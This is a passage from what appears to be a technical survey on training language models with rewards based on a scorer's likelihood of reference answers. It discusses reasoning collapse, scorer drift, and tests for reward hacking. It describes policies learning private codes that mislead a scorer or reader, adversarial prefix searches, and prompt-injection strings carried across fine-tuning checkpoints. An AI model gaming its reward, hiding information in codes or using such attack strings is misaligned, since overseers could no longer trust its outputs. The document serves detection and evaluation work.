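A tester can also damage the new text and measure how far the new scorer's likelihood falls. If deleting most of the reasoning barely changes the score, the reward depends little on the reasoning's content.

Viteri and colleagues damaged the reasoning in five ways: deleting random tokens, cutting off the beginning, cutting off the end, replacing characters, and replacing digits. They compared a policy that had to answer from its reasoning alone with one trained in the same way but also shown the question when answering. Averaged over the five kinds of damage, the policy that saw only its reasoning lost more accuracy on four of the five question sets. The difference was 25.0 percentage points on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but only 5.3 on GSM8K. A scorer that sees the question can often work around damaged reasoning, and most methods in this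 family show the scorer the question.

On long additions, damaging the reasoning lowered the likelihood slightly more for the policy that saw the question. Viteri and colleagues suggest that this happened because the damaged calculations contradicted the intact numbers in the question. A drop in likelihood can therefore reflect contradiction or unfamiliar text as well as lost information. It helps to add a gentler kind of damage by swapping in reasoning that the same policy wrote for another question, which has the usual style and length but the wrong content. If the score stays high after this swap, the scorer is responding mostly to style.

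Deletion cannot distinguish reasoning from a code, because damaging a code would lower the score too. If deletion and swapping both lower a text's score, and the text also helps an unrelated model, it is much more likely to contain real reasoning.

### Held-out questions and correctness

Filling in the table separately for training and held-out questions helps to interpret the drift. If old text gains 0.8 on the training questions but only 0.1 on the held-out ones, the scorer has mostly memorised answers. Similar gains on both suggest it has learned something general, though perhaps only the answer format.

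Finally, the tester should check whether correct answers tend to score higher than incorrect ones. Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, tested a related score, which measures how much more probable a solution becomes when the model sees a helpful explanation instead of a misleading one. On problems from the 2025 AIME, it ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, no better than chance. Five training runs that used the score reached 24.2–33.9% accuracy, while training on correctness alone reached 64.2%.

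On biology questions, with another model and a score based on the known answer, the corresponding ranking figures were 81.3–92.4%, and training improved held-out accuracy. These scores apply to the solution and not to the reference answer, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they show that a likelihood gain can be informative on one task and useless on another. In the two-by-two table, the equivalent check is to let the policy finish its answer after each new text, then compare how well each scorer separates the texts that led to correct answers from the rest.

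### The collapse of reasoning on long proofs

Kwiatkowski and colleagues show why the no-reasoning comparison matters. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the self-scored log-probability reward on NuminaProof, a set of mathematical proofs, and on MATH, a set of problems with short answers. They also fine-tuned the same model to give the reference answers without reasoning.

| Data and training | Reasoning length in tokens | Perplexity of reference answer | Success with most likely tokens | Success when sampling |
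|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs, starting policy | 474.0 | 3.62 | – | – |
| Proofs, log-probability reward | 9.1 | 3.04 | – | – |
| Proofs, fine-tuning without reasoning | 5.0 | 3.04 | – | – |
| MATH, starting policy | 326.8 | 67.29 | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| MATH, log-probability reward | 299.0 | 2.21 | 43.3% | 34.7% |
| MATH, correctness reward | 321.0 | 13.87 | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| MATH, fine-tuning without reasoning | 5.0 | 2.63 | 14.4% | 10.0% |

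The lengths include formatting tokens, so nine tokens leave room for almost no reasoning. On proofs, training with the reward raised the reference answer's average per-token log-probability by 0.175, and fine-tuning without reasoning raised it by 0.174. The gain from the reward therefore almost certainly came from removing the reasoning and learning to predict proofs directly. The same collapse occurred with a Qwen model, and with both models on Alpaca, a set of general instructions with mostly long answers.

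On MATH, the reasoning became shorter at first, then recovered. It clearly mattered, since with greedy decoding the model trained with the reward succeeded three times as often as the model fine-tuned without reasoning. But average log-probability rose from −4.21 to −0.79 with the reward and to −0.97 with direct fine-tuning, so the model that writes no reasoning got about 95% of the increase. A tester who looked only at log-probabilities could conclude that the reasoning was nearly worthless.

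As on DeepScaleR, the log-probability reward did worse than the correctness reward only when the policy sampled its answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues explain that the log-probability reward discourages confident errors, so the policy spreads probability over several plausible answers. Sampling then picks the less likely answers more often.

They did not re-score saved text, so nobody can fill in the two-by-two table for these runs. Even a complete table could be misread. Before training, the reference answer was more probable directly after the question than after the policy's own reasoning, so deleting that reasoning would count as better text under the old scorer even though no reasoning had improved.

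### Why the reasoning disappeared

Kwiatkowski and colleagues took 100 problems from each of the two data sets and sampled 1,000 reasoning texts per problem from the starting policy. Within a problem, longer texts tended to give the reference answer a lower log-probability. When they pooled all the proof problems, the correlation became slightly positive. The group comparison uses only differences within a problem, so it rewarded shorter texts from the start. Raw probabilities showed no such correlation within a problem, and training on them did not shorten the reasoning on MATH.

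This explains the initial fall but not why length recovered only on MATH. Kwiatkowski and colleagues consider two explanations. Long reasoning may take longer to train because it is harder to tell which of its many tokens deserve credit, so short texts would score better early in training, until the long ones caught up. But this doesn't explain why raw-probability rewards caused no dip on MATH, and it suggests that forcing the policy to keep writing should have helped. The other is that a long answer gives the model enough tokens to do the necessary computation internally while it predicts the answer, whereas a short answer gives it too few, so written reasoning remains useful. They propose testing this on data sets with answers of intermediate length.

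They also tried to prevent the collapse. One method was a stronger KL penalty. Another subtracted reward for every token by which a text fell short of a minimum length $l_0$:

$$R_{\text{length}}(z)=r\,\min\{|z|-l_0,\,0\}.$$

They tried minimum lengths of 100, 150, 300 and 500 tokens, and set $r$ to roughly offset what the policy gained by shortening its text in the first 40 steps. Both methods kept the reasoning longer, but the reference answer became less probable as they strengthened the penalty. This suggests that the retained text made the answer harder for the scorer to predict. It doesn't prove that reasoning cannot help with proofs, because the length penalty doesn't distinguish useful arguments from filler.

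A third attempt addressed the possibility that the starting model was not used to giving a proof after a chain of thought. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model to predict reference answers after saved reasoning from the starting policy, without training it to write that reasoning. This deliberately produces scorer drift on the saved text. Reasoning length settled at 100–200 tokens during reinforcement learning, but perplexity still only matched that of fine-tuning without reasoning.

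The collapse may be temporary, and short runs may end before the model recovers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that Tang and colleagues trained JEPO about ten times longer, with larger batches and a lower learning rate, and eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on long answers.

Reasoning can disappear without a live scorer. *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) reports a similar collapse with ordinary rewards for correct labels. After about 70 steps, the policy stopped reasoning because guessing the label directly earned at least as much reward. On proofs, the starting weights already gave shorter text a higher reward, so a frozen scorer with the same reward would probably have pushed the policy in the same direction. A tester could have seen this before training by comparing the scores of the starting policy's own reasoning and an empty string.

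## Repeating the prefix search during training

A tester can re-score attack strings in the same way as saved reasoning text. At each checkpoint, the tester puts the best strings from the search on the starting weights back into the reward template and checks whether any of them now raises the likelihood of the reference answers. This takes little compute, but it covers only strings that looked promising before training. The original search discarded every phrase that had no effect with the starting weights, and training can make such a phrase effective. To find it, the tester has to repeat the search on the later weights.

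### How an inert phrase can gain an effect

A toy model with invented numbers illustrates the process. There is one question with a one-token answer, and the probability of the correct token is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(b+wx),\qquad \sigma(v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-v}},$$

where $x$ is 1 if the reasoning text contains a certain phrase $s$ and 0 if it doesn't. The answer's log-odds are therefore $b$ without the phrase and $b+w$ with it. At the start $b=w=0$, so the answer has a probability of 0.5 either way and $s$ has no lift. Half the samples contain $s$, and the learning rate is 1.

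Suppose training follows the gradient that Kwiatkowski and colleagues give for the log-probability reward, including the supervised term. After each sample, that term raises the log-odds of the correct answer by one minus its probability, which is 0.5 here. Every sample raises $b$, but only samples containing $s$ raise $w$, so one step gives $b=0.5$ and $w=0.25$. The answer's log-probability is now −0.387 with the phrase and −0.474 without it, so the lift of $s$ has risen from zero to 0.087.

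From then on, the reinforcement term also favours $s$. If $\rho$ is the share of samples containing $s$, each step raises the log-odds of $\rho$ by $\rho(1-\rho)$ times the current lift. The policy then writes $s$ more often, so more of the supervised training happens after $s$, which increases $w$.

| Step | $b$ | $w$ | Samples with $s$ | Lift, live scorer | Lift, frozen scorer | Correct answers |
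|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 50.0% | 0.087 | 0 | 65.1% |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 50.5% | 0.106 | 0 | 74.0% |
| 3 | 1.11 | 0.52 | 51.2% | 0.106 | 0 | 79.5% |
| 5 | 1.48 | 0.67 | 52.5% | 0.095 | 0 | 85.8% |
| 10 | 2.04 | 0.88 | 55.1% | 0.070 | 0 | 92.0% |

The frozen scorer keeps $b=w=0$, so it gives $s$ a lift of zero throughout. The policy does answer correctly 92% of the time by step 10, but the phrase contributes little to that success. If the policy had never written $s$, the same ten steps would have raised only $b$ and brought success to 90.6%.

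The lift peaks early and then fades because it can't exceed $-\log\sigma(b)$, the log-probability still missing without the phrase. This fading doesn't protect a method that divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the samples contain $s$ and the rewards differ only by the lift, the advantages are +1 and −1 however small the lift is. The lift also fades only on questions the policy has nearly mastered. If $w$ carries over to a new question whose log-odds are still 0, the phrase has a lift of 0.35 there at step 10.

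How much a phrase gains depends on how often the policy writes it. After one step, the lift of $s$ is 0.019 when it appears in a tenth of the samples and 0.161 when it appears in all of them, although comparing samples no longer reinforces it in the second case. If a method drops the supervised term, $b$ and $w$ would never change in this model, but they could still change in a real network because its weights are shared.

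Experiments with filler text support the idea that training can make an inert string useful. *Think before you speak* (2023) added meaningless pause tokens to a model's input. The tokens helped when the model had seen them in both pretraining and fine-tuning. When they appeared only in fine-tuning, gains were rarer and smaller, and performance on some tasks fell. Brauer and colleagues note that filler dots did not help earlier commercial models, but several recent ones benefit without training on filler. A large Qwen 3 model gained four points on one of their tasks but did not improve on addition.

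### What one phrase can do on every question

The toy model has only one question. Across many questions, a fixed phrase can raise the likelihood only of what the reference answers have in common. Wallace and colleagues found a trigger that made a reading-comprehension model give the same violent answer to 72% of "why" questions. Such a trigger would work as a reward hack only if the reference answers were often the same.

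Besides announcing a format, a universal phrase can lead the scorer to work out more of the answer itself. For example, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy on small systems of equations from 31% to 61%. The policy can also produce such filler on its own. When Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words, it wrote counting sequences that raised its accuracy on these problems from 28.7% to 45.8%. Such text explains nothing, but the reward for it reflects a real gain in accuracy.

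### Codes that depend on the question

A policy can get around the limit by writing different phrases for different answers. Suppose the answer is one of four equally common letters, and the scorer gives each a probability of 0.25. During training, the scorer comes to associate four stock openings with the four letters, so that each opening raises the probability of its letter to 0.7 and lowers each of the others to 0.1. A policy that can identify the answer and picks the matching opening gets a lift of 1.03. But if a universal search puts any one of these openings before every question, the average lift is −0.43, so the search would reject all four.

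Such a code has the most to offer where the scorer sees less than the policy does. If both see the whole question $p$, and neither has trained on it, the text $z$ depends only on $p$ and on random sampling. The text then contains no information about the reference answer beyond what is in the question:

$$I(a^*;z\mid p)=0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The text can still save the scorer work by passing on the result of a long calculation, in code or in plain words. But if the scorer sees only part of the question, the text can also pass on the missing part. Ranard's template has this property, because it leaves out the preceding text that the forecaster reads. If a live scorer used that template, a policy could learn to pack the paper's notation into a few odd symbols and earn reward without forecasting anything. A frozen scorer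 can't learn a new code, so the policy would have to find one that the scorer already understands.

In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, Capone (2026) showed that two networks can learn a code from reward alone. One network received worked examples of a rule for transforming a grid and sent eight arbitrary symbols to a second network, which had to apply the rule to a new grid without access to the examples. When training moved from simple rules to complex ones, the pair solved 15.8% of unfamiliar three-step rules. On held-out two-step rules, replacing the message with one from another example reduced exact solutions to about 1%, so the code depended on the rule.

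When Capone mixed simple and complex rules from the start, the first network sent nearly the same message every time, and success on the three-step rules fell to 2.3%. The second network learned to ignore the message, so varying it earned no reward. An extra reward for messages that depended on the examples restored success to 15.0%. In a small pilot with two copies of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the code collapsed in all eight runs without that extra reward. A code is therefore possible, but a policy trained only on reward may well settle on one fixed phrase instead.

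Codes can also look like ordinary English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that trains two models together. A writer describes another model's internal state in words, and a reader tries to reconstruct that state from the description alone. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) trained such pairs on synthetic texts with known content. In all five standard runs, the writer made false statements that the reader relied on. Across the affected parts of the texts, altering these statements changed the reconstruction in 53–89% of cases. With a separately trained reader, this fell to 8–23% while true statements kept their effect, so the false wording was a private code between the writer and its original reader.

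Larger pretrained models give less cause for concern. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an uninvolved model rewrite the descriptions from one released pair while keeping their meaning. The rewriting reduced performance only 2.1% as much as substituting a description of a different internal state, so the exact wording hardly mattered. The reasoning texts in the experiment by Viteri and colleagues also became more helpful to unrelated models, even though hiding the question from the scorer gave the model more room to use a code. Both results suggest models fluent in ordinary language tend to keep using it. But the results cover only one released pair and one training method, so a tester should still check.

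Paraphrasing the policy's reasoning texts is a simple way to check for codes that a universal search misses. At each checkpoint, an unrelated model paraphrases the texts, and both the live scorer and an outside scorer score the original and paraphrased versions. A small drop in the live scorer's score after paraphrasing is normal, because that scorer has adapted to the policy's style. A large drop under the live scorer with almost none under the outside scorer suggests that the original wording contains a private code.

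### Whether attack strings survive weight updates

The evidence is mixed on whether old strings keep their effect, so re-scoring them may not reliably track even known weaknesses. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested 45 kinds of attack on a released model called Laya and on a fine-tuned version. Attacks that worked well on one also tended to work well on the other (rank correlation 0.95), but the average success rate for injected text fell from 55.8% to 31.2% after fine-tuning. Adding examples of injection attacks to the fine-tuning data reduced it to 2.7%. *TransferBreaker* (2026) fine-tuned speech recognisers on Polish recordings, then tested them on distorted audio designed to fool the original models. After fine-tuning on 1,000 hours of recordings, the word error rate was still about 82%, only 4–5 points lower than after 30 hours.

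By contrast, *Snare* (2026) found that strings optimised on three base models never worked once the researchers had added LoRA adapters designed as a defence. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, showed that strings meant to make models answer harmful requests also transfer unreliably between unrelated models. Ordinary fine-tuning thus seems to weaken attacks gradually, while training designed to counter them can stop them from working. Self-scored training may do neither, since it can strengthen a phrase the policy already uses.

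A string that stops working doesn't show that the weakness has gone. In *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025) attacked models fine-tuned to ignore instructions hidden in documents. They ran a search on successive fine-tuning checkpoints, starting each time from the string found on the previous one. For one Llama model, this produced a single string, optimised on 10 prompts, that worked on 75.3% of 198 new ones. Because of its starting point, a search on the final weights alone produced a string that worked on none of the new prompts, even with as many steps as the whole series of searches.

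No published study appears to have repeated a prefix search over the checkpoints of a self-scored run. The experiment by Yang and colleagues is the closest template, but their fine-tuning was meant to remove the weakness, and their strings had to produce one fixed output, which is easier than raising the likelihood of a different answer for every question.

### A schedule for the searches

1. Save the starting weights and further checkpoints at widening intervals, such as steps 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. The early ones matter because a phrase's lift may peak and fade, as in the toy model. Add a checkpoint after any sudden rise in reward or fall in reasoning length. Yang and colleagues got the best balance of cost and success by choosing checkpoints according to the size of the training gradient.
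2. Run a fresh search at each checkpoint with the same questions, string lengths, number of restarts and number of candidates as on the starting weights. With a larger budget later on, the scorer would seem to have become easier to hack even if it hadn't.
3. Run another search of the same size from the previous checkpoint's best string, and one from phrases that have become common in the policy's own text. Give the starting weights one long search with the combined budget of the whole carried-over series, because the carried-over string has had many more steps of optimisation.
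4. Score every winning string under every saved set of weights on held-out questions, each time against a control scored with the same weights.
5. Count how often the policy writes each winning string or something close to it.

A tester who kept only the first and last weights can still approximate the carried-over search. Yang and colleagues made 51 artificial checkpoints by blending the original and fine-tuned weights in varying proportions, and their attack using them succeeded on 18 of 20 prompts.

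A prefix search needs a separate score for the string it starts from. *FlipJev* (2026) searched for one universal string per data set that would make models change their decisions about documents, with a fixed budget of 5,000 candidates. The strings changed 43% of decisions on 264 held-out documents, while a neutral note changed none. On emails, the initial text changed 2 of 30 decisions and the optimised version changed 14. When a search starts from the phrase the policy uses most, this comparison separates the effect the phrase gained in training from the effect the search added.

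### Reading old strings on new weights and new strings on old weights

Scoring each string under both sets of weights gives a version of the two-by-two table for attack strings.

| Where the search found the string | Lift under starting weights | Lift under later weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Yes | Yes | The original weakness survived |
| Starting weights | Yes | No | This string stopped working, but similar ones may still work |
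| Later weights | Yes | Yes | The original search missed it |
| Later weights | No | Yes | The string gained its effect during training |

Only the last row shows that the scorer became hackable in a way the frozen test could not have detected. If a string already works on the starting weights, the original search was probably too weak, and the tester should repeat it with a larger budget. In intermediate cases, the change in lift is more informative than a yes-or-no result.

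The tester can search directly for acquired effects by maximising the difference between the two lifts:

$$\max_s\ \bigl[\text{lift}_t(s)-\text{lift}_0(s)\bigr].$$

*Model Correlation Detection via Random Selection Probing* (2025) uses a similar objective to identify related models. A prefix such as "output letter c" makes the letter more likely under almost any model, so the method penalises prefixes that also work on an unrelated model. The remaining prefixes depend on features of one model family. In the search repeated during training, subtracting a prefix's lift under the starting weights removes general priming and leaves the lift that training added.

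Even a string in the last row may work simply because the policy learned the reference answers. To check, the tester can fine-tune a copy of the starting model on the same answers without reasoning text, then use that copy to score the string. A similar lift would mean that learning the answers was enough. If the string works only in the self-scored run and the policy has been writing it, co-adaptation is the more likely cause. A second run with another random seed shows how much such results vary by chance. In *Antares-Smaug*, average attack success differed by 1.7 points between two fine-tuning runs that were identical except for the seed.

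If the policy hasn't written a winning string, the weakness exists but training hasn't exploited it, because the group comparison can't reinforce a string that appears in no sample. The policy may still find the string later, so it belongs in the set to re-score at the next checkpoint.

If the search finds nothing at any checkpoint, the tester should repeat the optimiser check from before training, this time with an effect learned through training. To create one, the tester can train a copy of a checkpoint to predict reference answers, with a chosen phrase before half of them, until the phrase has a lift of about 0.03. The search should then find that phrase or another string with at least as much lift. If it doesn't, it would probably also have missed an effect of that size in the real run.

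## Choosing a frozen, lagged or live scorer

Two published experiments vary the scorer in a reward based on the likelihood of a reference answer, and their results seem to conflict. In *NOVER*, training broke down when the scorer stayed frozen, but Miao and colleagues got better results from a frozen scorer than from letting the policy score itself. The conflict matters to a tester because the weights searched before training stay in use for the whole run only if the scorer is frozen.

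### Training without synchronisation

The ablation in *NOVER* starts from a simplified reward with two parts. One rewards correct formatting, and the other depends on how a sample's reasoning ranks within its group, judged by the perplexity of the reference answer. When the scorer was frozen at its starting weights, some runs produced increasingly long, garbled reasoning that broke the required format. In others, the reasoning shrank to almost nothing, such as a keyword naming the subject of the problem. *NOVER* attributes both failures to the changing policy diverging from the frozen scorer.

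Moving the scorer a tenth of the way towards the policy every 100 steps helped a lot, but the reasoning still exploded occasionally. Stable training also needed two changes to the reward. An efficiency reward credits a sample for every other sample in its group that it beats on both perplexity and brevity. A conditional rule withholds the likelihood and efficiency rewards whenever the format is wrong. With these two changes alone, a failing run recovered, but it then failed and recovered again from time to time. With the scorer updates as well, training stayed stable for more than 200,000 steps.

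The evidence for this sequence is a plot of completion length. It shows which runs broke down, but not how much accuracy a lagged scorer adds over a frozen one. Length is also an ambiguous sign of hacking. Responses grew longer without any rise in reward in Agnihotri and Kapoor's run, which showed no sign of hacking.

The reward formula suggests another cause for the long, garbled text. Before ranking the samples, *NOVER* adjusts the perplexity for the number of reasoning tokens $|z|$:

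$$P(z)=\exp\left(\frac{-\ell(z)}{1+\ln|z|}\right).$$

A lower $P$ earns a higher rank, and the divisor rises from 5.6 for 100 tokens to 7.9 for 1,000. A 1,000-token text that gives the reference answer an average log-probability of −1.4 therefore outranks a 100-token text that gives it −1.0. The policy can gain by padding its text, whichever weights are used for scoring. In the stripped-down version, text with broken formatting could still earn this reward.

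Padding would explain why explosions still occurred with synchronisation and why a reward for brevity helped. It doesn't explain the runs in which reasoning disappeared, because the same divisor penalises short texts. However, when Li and colleagues used their frozen critic as a continuous reward, responses became shorter or longer depending on how strongly they had corrected its score for length, and accuracy eventually fell in all of these runs. The parallel is loose because their critic predicts success and does not measure likelihood, but the results show that a frozen scorer with an imperfect length correction can produce both kinds of failure.

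### Frozen scorers and self-scoring in medical diagnosis

Miao and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy for 180 steps to search medical documents, summarise them and name a diagnosis, then repeated the training with different scorers. Their test score is the average of exact match and a measure that gives partial credit for diagnoses close to the correct one in the ICD-10 classification of diseases. Of the four test sets, only MedDDx-Plus comes from the same source as the training data.

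| Scorer | MedDDx-Plus | MedQA | MedXpertQA | RJUA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 46.36 | 8.85 | 8.23 | 21.61 | 21.26 |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-3B | 59.92 | 10.85 | 9.71 | 18.38 | 24.72 |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-7B | 61.02 | 9.80 | 10.54 | 18.15 | 24.88 |
| Frozen Qwen2.5-32B | 61.67 | 9.47 | 10.37 | 19.17 | 25.17 |
| Frozen Baichuan2-13B | 63.54 | 10.15 | 8.12 | 18.99 | 25.20 |
| Frozen Baichuan-M2-32B | 60.96 | 8.80 | 7.93 | 22.95 | 25.16 |
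| *Number of test cases* | *1,003* | *200* | *505* | *211* | |

The first two rows are the most informative comparison because the policy and the frozen scorer are the same size and come from the same model family. Freezing the scorer raised the average by 3.46 points, and about 98% of that gain came from MedDDx-Plus. The averages over the other three sets were practically the same, at 12.90 with self-scoring and 12.98 with the frozen scorer.

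Self-scoring led by 3.23 points on RJUA, a set of urology consultations. With 211 cases, that lead is probably within sampling error, and the frozen scorers' results on this set differ by more than that, ranging from 18.15 to 22.95. Sampling error cannot explain the 13.56-point gap on MedDDx-Plus.

Increasing the scorer's size from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters raised the average by only 0.45, and the medically specialised Baichuan-M2 did no better than the general-purpose Baichuan2. A small frozen scorer was good enough for this task, and searching for attack strings against it takes much less compute.

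An appendix separates the part of the likelihood reward that scores the retrieved documents from the part that scores the summaries the policy writes.

| Policy size | What the scorer sees | Self-scored average | Frozen-scorer average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Summaries | 21.63 | 23.07 | 1.44 |
| 3B | Documents | 22.99 | 23.59 | 0.60 |
| 3B | Both | 21.26 | 24.72 | 3.46 |
| 7B | Summaries | 24.59 | 26.81 | 2.22 |
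| 7B | Documents | 23.41 | 25.77 | 2.36 |

The frozen scorer won all five comparisons, but the individual results are less consistent. In the 3B run with both parts, self-scoring lost on MedQA and won on RJUA. In the 7B run with documents alone, it won on MedQA by 3.80 points and lost on RJUA by 6.11. At 3B, self-scoring also did worse with both parts than with either one alone. The two parts may interfere with each other under a live scorer, or the difference may be random variation between runs. Each configuration has only one score, with no spread over random seeds.

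Miao and colleagues attribute the gap to reward drift, which is why they freeze the scorer. As evidence, they compare their method's gradient sizes late in training with those of IGPO, the self-scored method by Wang and colleagues. IGPO's gradient sizes varied more relative to their mean (25% versus 18%), but their standard deviation was slightly lower (0.16 versus 0.18). The relative variation was higher only because IGPO's gradients were smaller on average, so this is weak evidence of drift.

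Another possible cause is that the training diagnoses cover only 48 diseases. As the policy learns their names, the right one becomes more probable without any document, so the documents add less to a live scorer's likelihood. The likelihood reward would then fade on these questions. Yet a reward that only faded should leave the policy about as good as one trained without it. The baseline that the method builds on uses no likelihood reward and reached 50.06 on MedDDx-Plus, and a method that rewards final answers only by exact match reached 55.98. The self-scored run ended at 46.36. Unless that run was unlucky, the live score made the policy worse. Re-scoring saved documents and summaries with the starting and final weights would show whether the likelihood gain faded or changed which samples it favoured.

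### How far the two results conflict

*NOVER* compares a frozen scorer with a lagged one, and Miao and colleagues compare a frozen scorer with a fully live one. Neither paper tests all three. Both findings could be true if a lagged scorer were the best of the three, but that would not explain why a frozen scorer failed in one setting and worked in the other.

The main reason is probably how much of the total reward depends on likelihood. In *NOVER*, everything except the formatting reward does. In the diagnosis experiment, an exact match earns 1 and a correct format earns another 1, while the bonus for a summary is at most 0.1 and the bonus for documents stays below 0.67 over three searches. A policy that wrote garbled text there would lose far more reward than it could gain.

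Other methods that give a frozen scorer this supporting role have also trained well. *TRACE* (2026) trains search agents with an exact-match reward and adds credit for each turn that makes the reference answer more probable under a frozen copy of the starting policy. Its 4-billion-parameter agent averaged 34.0% on four search benchmarks, against 29.5% with the exact-match reward alone. At 30 billion parameters, the figures were 38.1% and 32.5%. Dou adds a similar frozen score to a reward for word overlap with the correct answer. Neither paper includes a self-scored version for comparison, so these results don't show whether a frozen scorer works better.

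A correctness reward doesn't make a frozen scorer safe either. When Miao and colleagues gave the document reward to individual turns instead of the whole response, the 7B policy's average fell from 25.77 to 2.43. In Dou's run, word overlap rose from 0.432 to 0.518 between steps 100 and 200, while exact matches fell from 24.2% to 15.0%. A tester should therefore log the measure of correctness that matters for the intended use, even if the training reward includes a related measure.

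The runs also differ in length, with up to 5,000 steps in *NOVER* and 180 in the diagnosis experiment. The amount of searching may differ much less. If the batch size of eight per GPU in *NOVER* counts responses, 5,000 steps on two GPUs produce 80,000 responses, compared with about 46,000 for Miao and colleagues. But the number of updates matters more for how far the policy moves from a frozen scorer. In 180 steps, the lagged scorer in *NOVER* would have synchronised once and kept 90% of its starting weights. After 1,000 steps, it would keep 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The diagnosis runs may therefore have ended before their frozen scorer became outdated.

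Freezing the scorer helped more with summaries than with retrieved documents at 3B, and about equally with both at 7B. This suggests that the policy's limited control over documents, which it influences only through its search queries, is not the main reason a frozen scorer might be safer with them than with reasoning text. If it were, freezing should have helped less with summaries, which the policy writes itself. The test is weak, though, because a summary earns a reward of at most 0.1.

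Finally, the reward formulas differ, and the formula can matter as much as the scorer. Chen and colleagues kept IGPO's live likelihood signal but changed how training normalises it, accumulates it over turns and limits each update. On questions that need several searches, these changes raised a 4-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 44.88% to 48.06%. Accuracy without any likelihood signal was 46.02%, so the live signal appeared to hurt with the original formula and help with the new one. The 3.18-point gain from changing the formula is close to the 3.46-point difference between scorers in the diagnosis experiment, although the two experiments used different benchmarks.

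The formula also determines whether drift in the scorer matters at all. In *TRACE*, the credit for turn $k+1$ is

$$\delta_k=\log\frac{-\ell_k+\epsilon}{-\ell_{k+1}+\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=0.1,$$

where $\ell_k$ is the reference answer's average log-probability after $k$ turns. Suppose a search raises it from −2.0 to −1.5, which earns a credit of 0.27. If a live scorer later gave both states a score 0.8 higher, the same search would earn 0.49. The method does not compare this credit with other samples in the group, so the shared shift would not cancel. Freezing the scorer prevents the problem. With a plain average log-probability compared within a group, there would be nothing to prevent.

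### A comparison that would settle the question

A controlled experiment would train the same policy with a frozen, a lagged and a live scorer. All runs would start from the same weights, so the three scorers would give identical rewards at the first step. The runs would also use the same training questions, template, reward formula, length correction, group size, KL penalty, learning rate and number of responses. The live runs would have to block the gradient through the score. Otherwise their updates would include the supervised term, and the experiment would test two changes at once.

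Each scorer should run with and without a correctness reward, since that difference is the most likely reason for the disagreement. With three random seeds, this makes 18 runs. The main outcome is correctness on held-out questions, with reasoning length as a supporting measure. During every run, the other two scorers can score the same samples with zero weight. Comparing the scores would show when the scorers begin to rank samples differently, and whether that happens before or after correctness starts to fall.

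This would not take much compute. According to *NOVER*, 1,000 steps with a 7-billion-parameter policy take about two hours on two H100 GPUs when responses have at most 1,024 tokens. Eighteen runs of 5,000 steps would therefore need about 360 GPU-hours, plus the extra scoring and the tests.

The experimenter must also decide how far the scorer should lag behind the policy. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) studies this choice in self-distillation, where a policy learns to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself that is given extra information, such as feedback on the policy's attempt. If the current policy replaces the copy every $M$ steps, the copy's average age is about $M/2$ steps. If the copy's weights instead move a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward the policy's at every step, their average age is about $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ steps. To compare the two schedules at similar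 average ages, the paper uses $\alpha=0.04$, which gives 24 steps, about the same as replacing the copy every 50 steps.

In a long run, the average age of the scorer in *NOVER* is between 900 and 1,000 steps, so a result for a copy 24 steps old may not apply to it. To support general conclusions about lagged scorers, an experiment should include at least one slow and one fast update schedule.

### Evidence from neighbouring methods

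No other experiment found here compares frozen and live scorers on the likelihood of a reference answer. Several compare them on related signals.

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses self-certainty, the confidence reward that Rahman and colleagues also tested. With a frozen scorer, the policy learned to raise its score by appending an extra, already solved problem to its answer. This took only about 100 updates of 224 responses each, or about 22,000 responses. The researchers saw no such hacking with a live scorer. These results are consistent with *NOVER*'s finding that a frozen score can fail when nothing else anchors the reward. However, Rahman and colleagues' runs collapsed even with a live scorer, so a live scorer doesn't reliably protect this reward.

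In *STEPS* (2026), a model marks the parts of a response that training should focus on. Average accuracy was 80.65% when the current policy did the marking and 79.67% when the starting model did it. The current policy marked responses only during the first 40 steps. Its gain of 1.90 points over ordinary training has a confidence interval that includes zero, so the smaller gap of 0.98 points between the two markers is not good evidence that either is better.

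Self-distillation experiments show larger differences. In *Vision-OPD* (2026), which trains models to notice fine details in images, using the current policy as its own teacher reduced accuracy to nearly zero. A frozen teacher gave 79.40%, and one that moved 5% of the way towards the policy at every step gave 79.68%. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) also reports that a live teacher made training diverge. Its frozen teacher was stable but consistently weaker than a moving-average teacher. In *VISD* (2026), which applies the method to video, a moving-average teacher led to a higher final reward than the current policy or a copy of it replaced every 10 steps.

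*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found the opposite for a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A frozen teacher did better than one that moved 5% of the way toward the policy at each step. Training made the policy more confident and its responses shorter, and a teacher that followed the policy then pushed it further in the same direction, which is the kind of feedback that makes moving scorers risky.

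These collapses are only limited evidence that likelihood rewards would fail in the same way. In self-distillation, the teacher sets a target for every token, so the policy learns the teacher's errors directly. With a likelihood reward, the scorer only changes how much each sample counts, and the reference answer stays fixed. Zhou and colleagues trained with a live scorer for thousands of steps and still improved accuracy.

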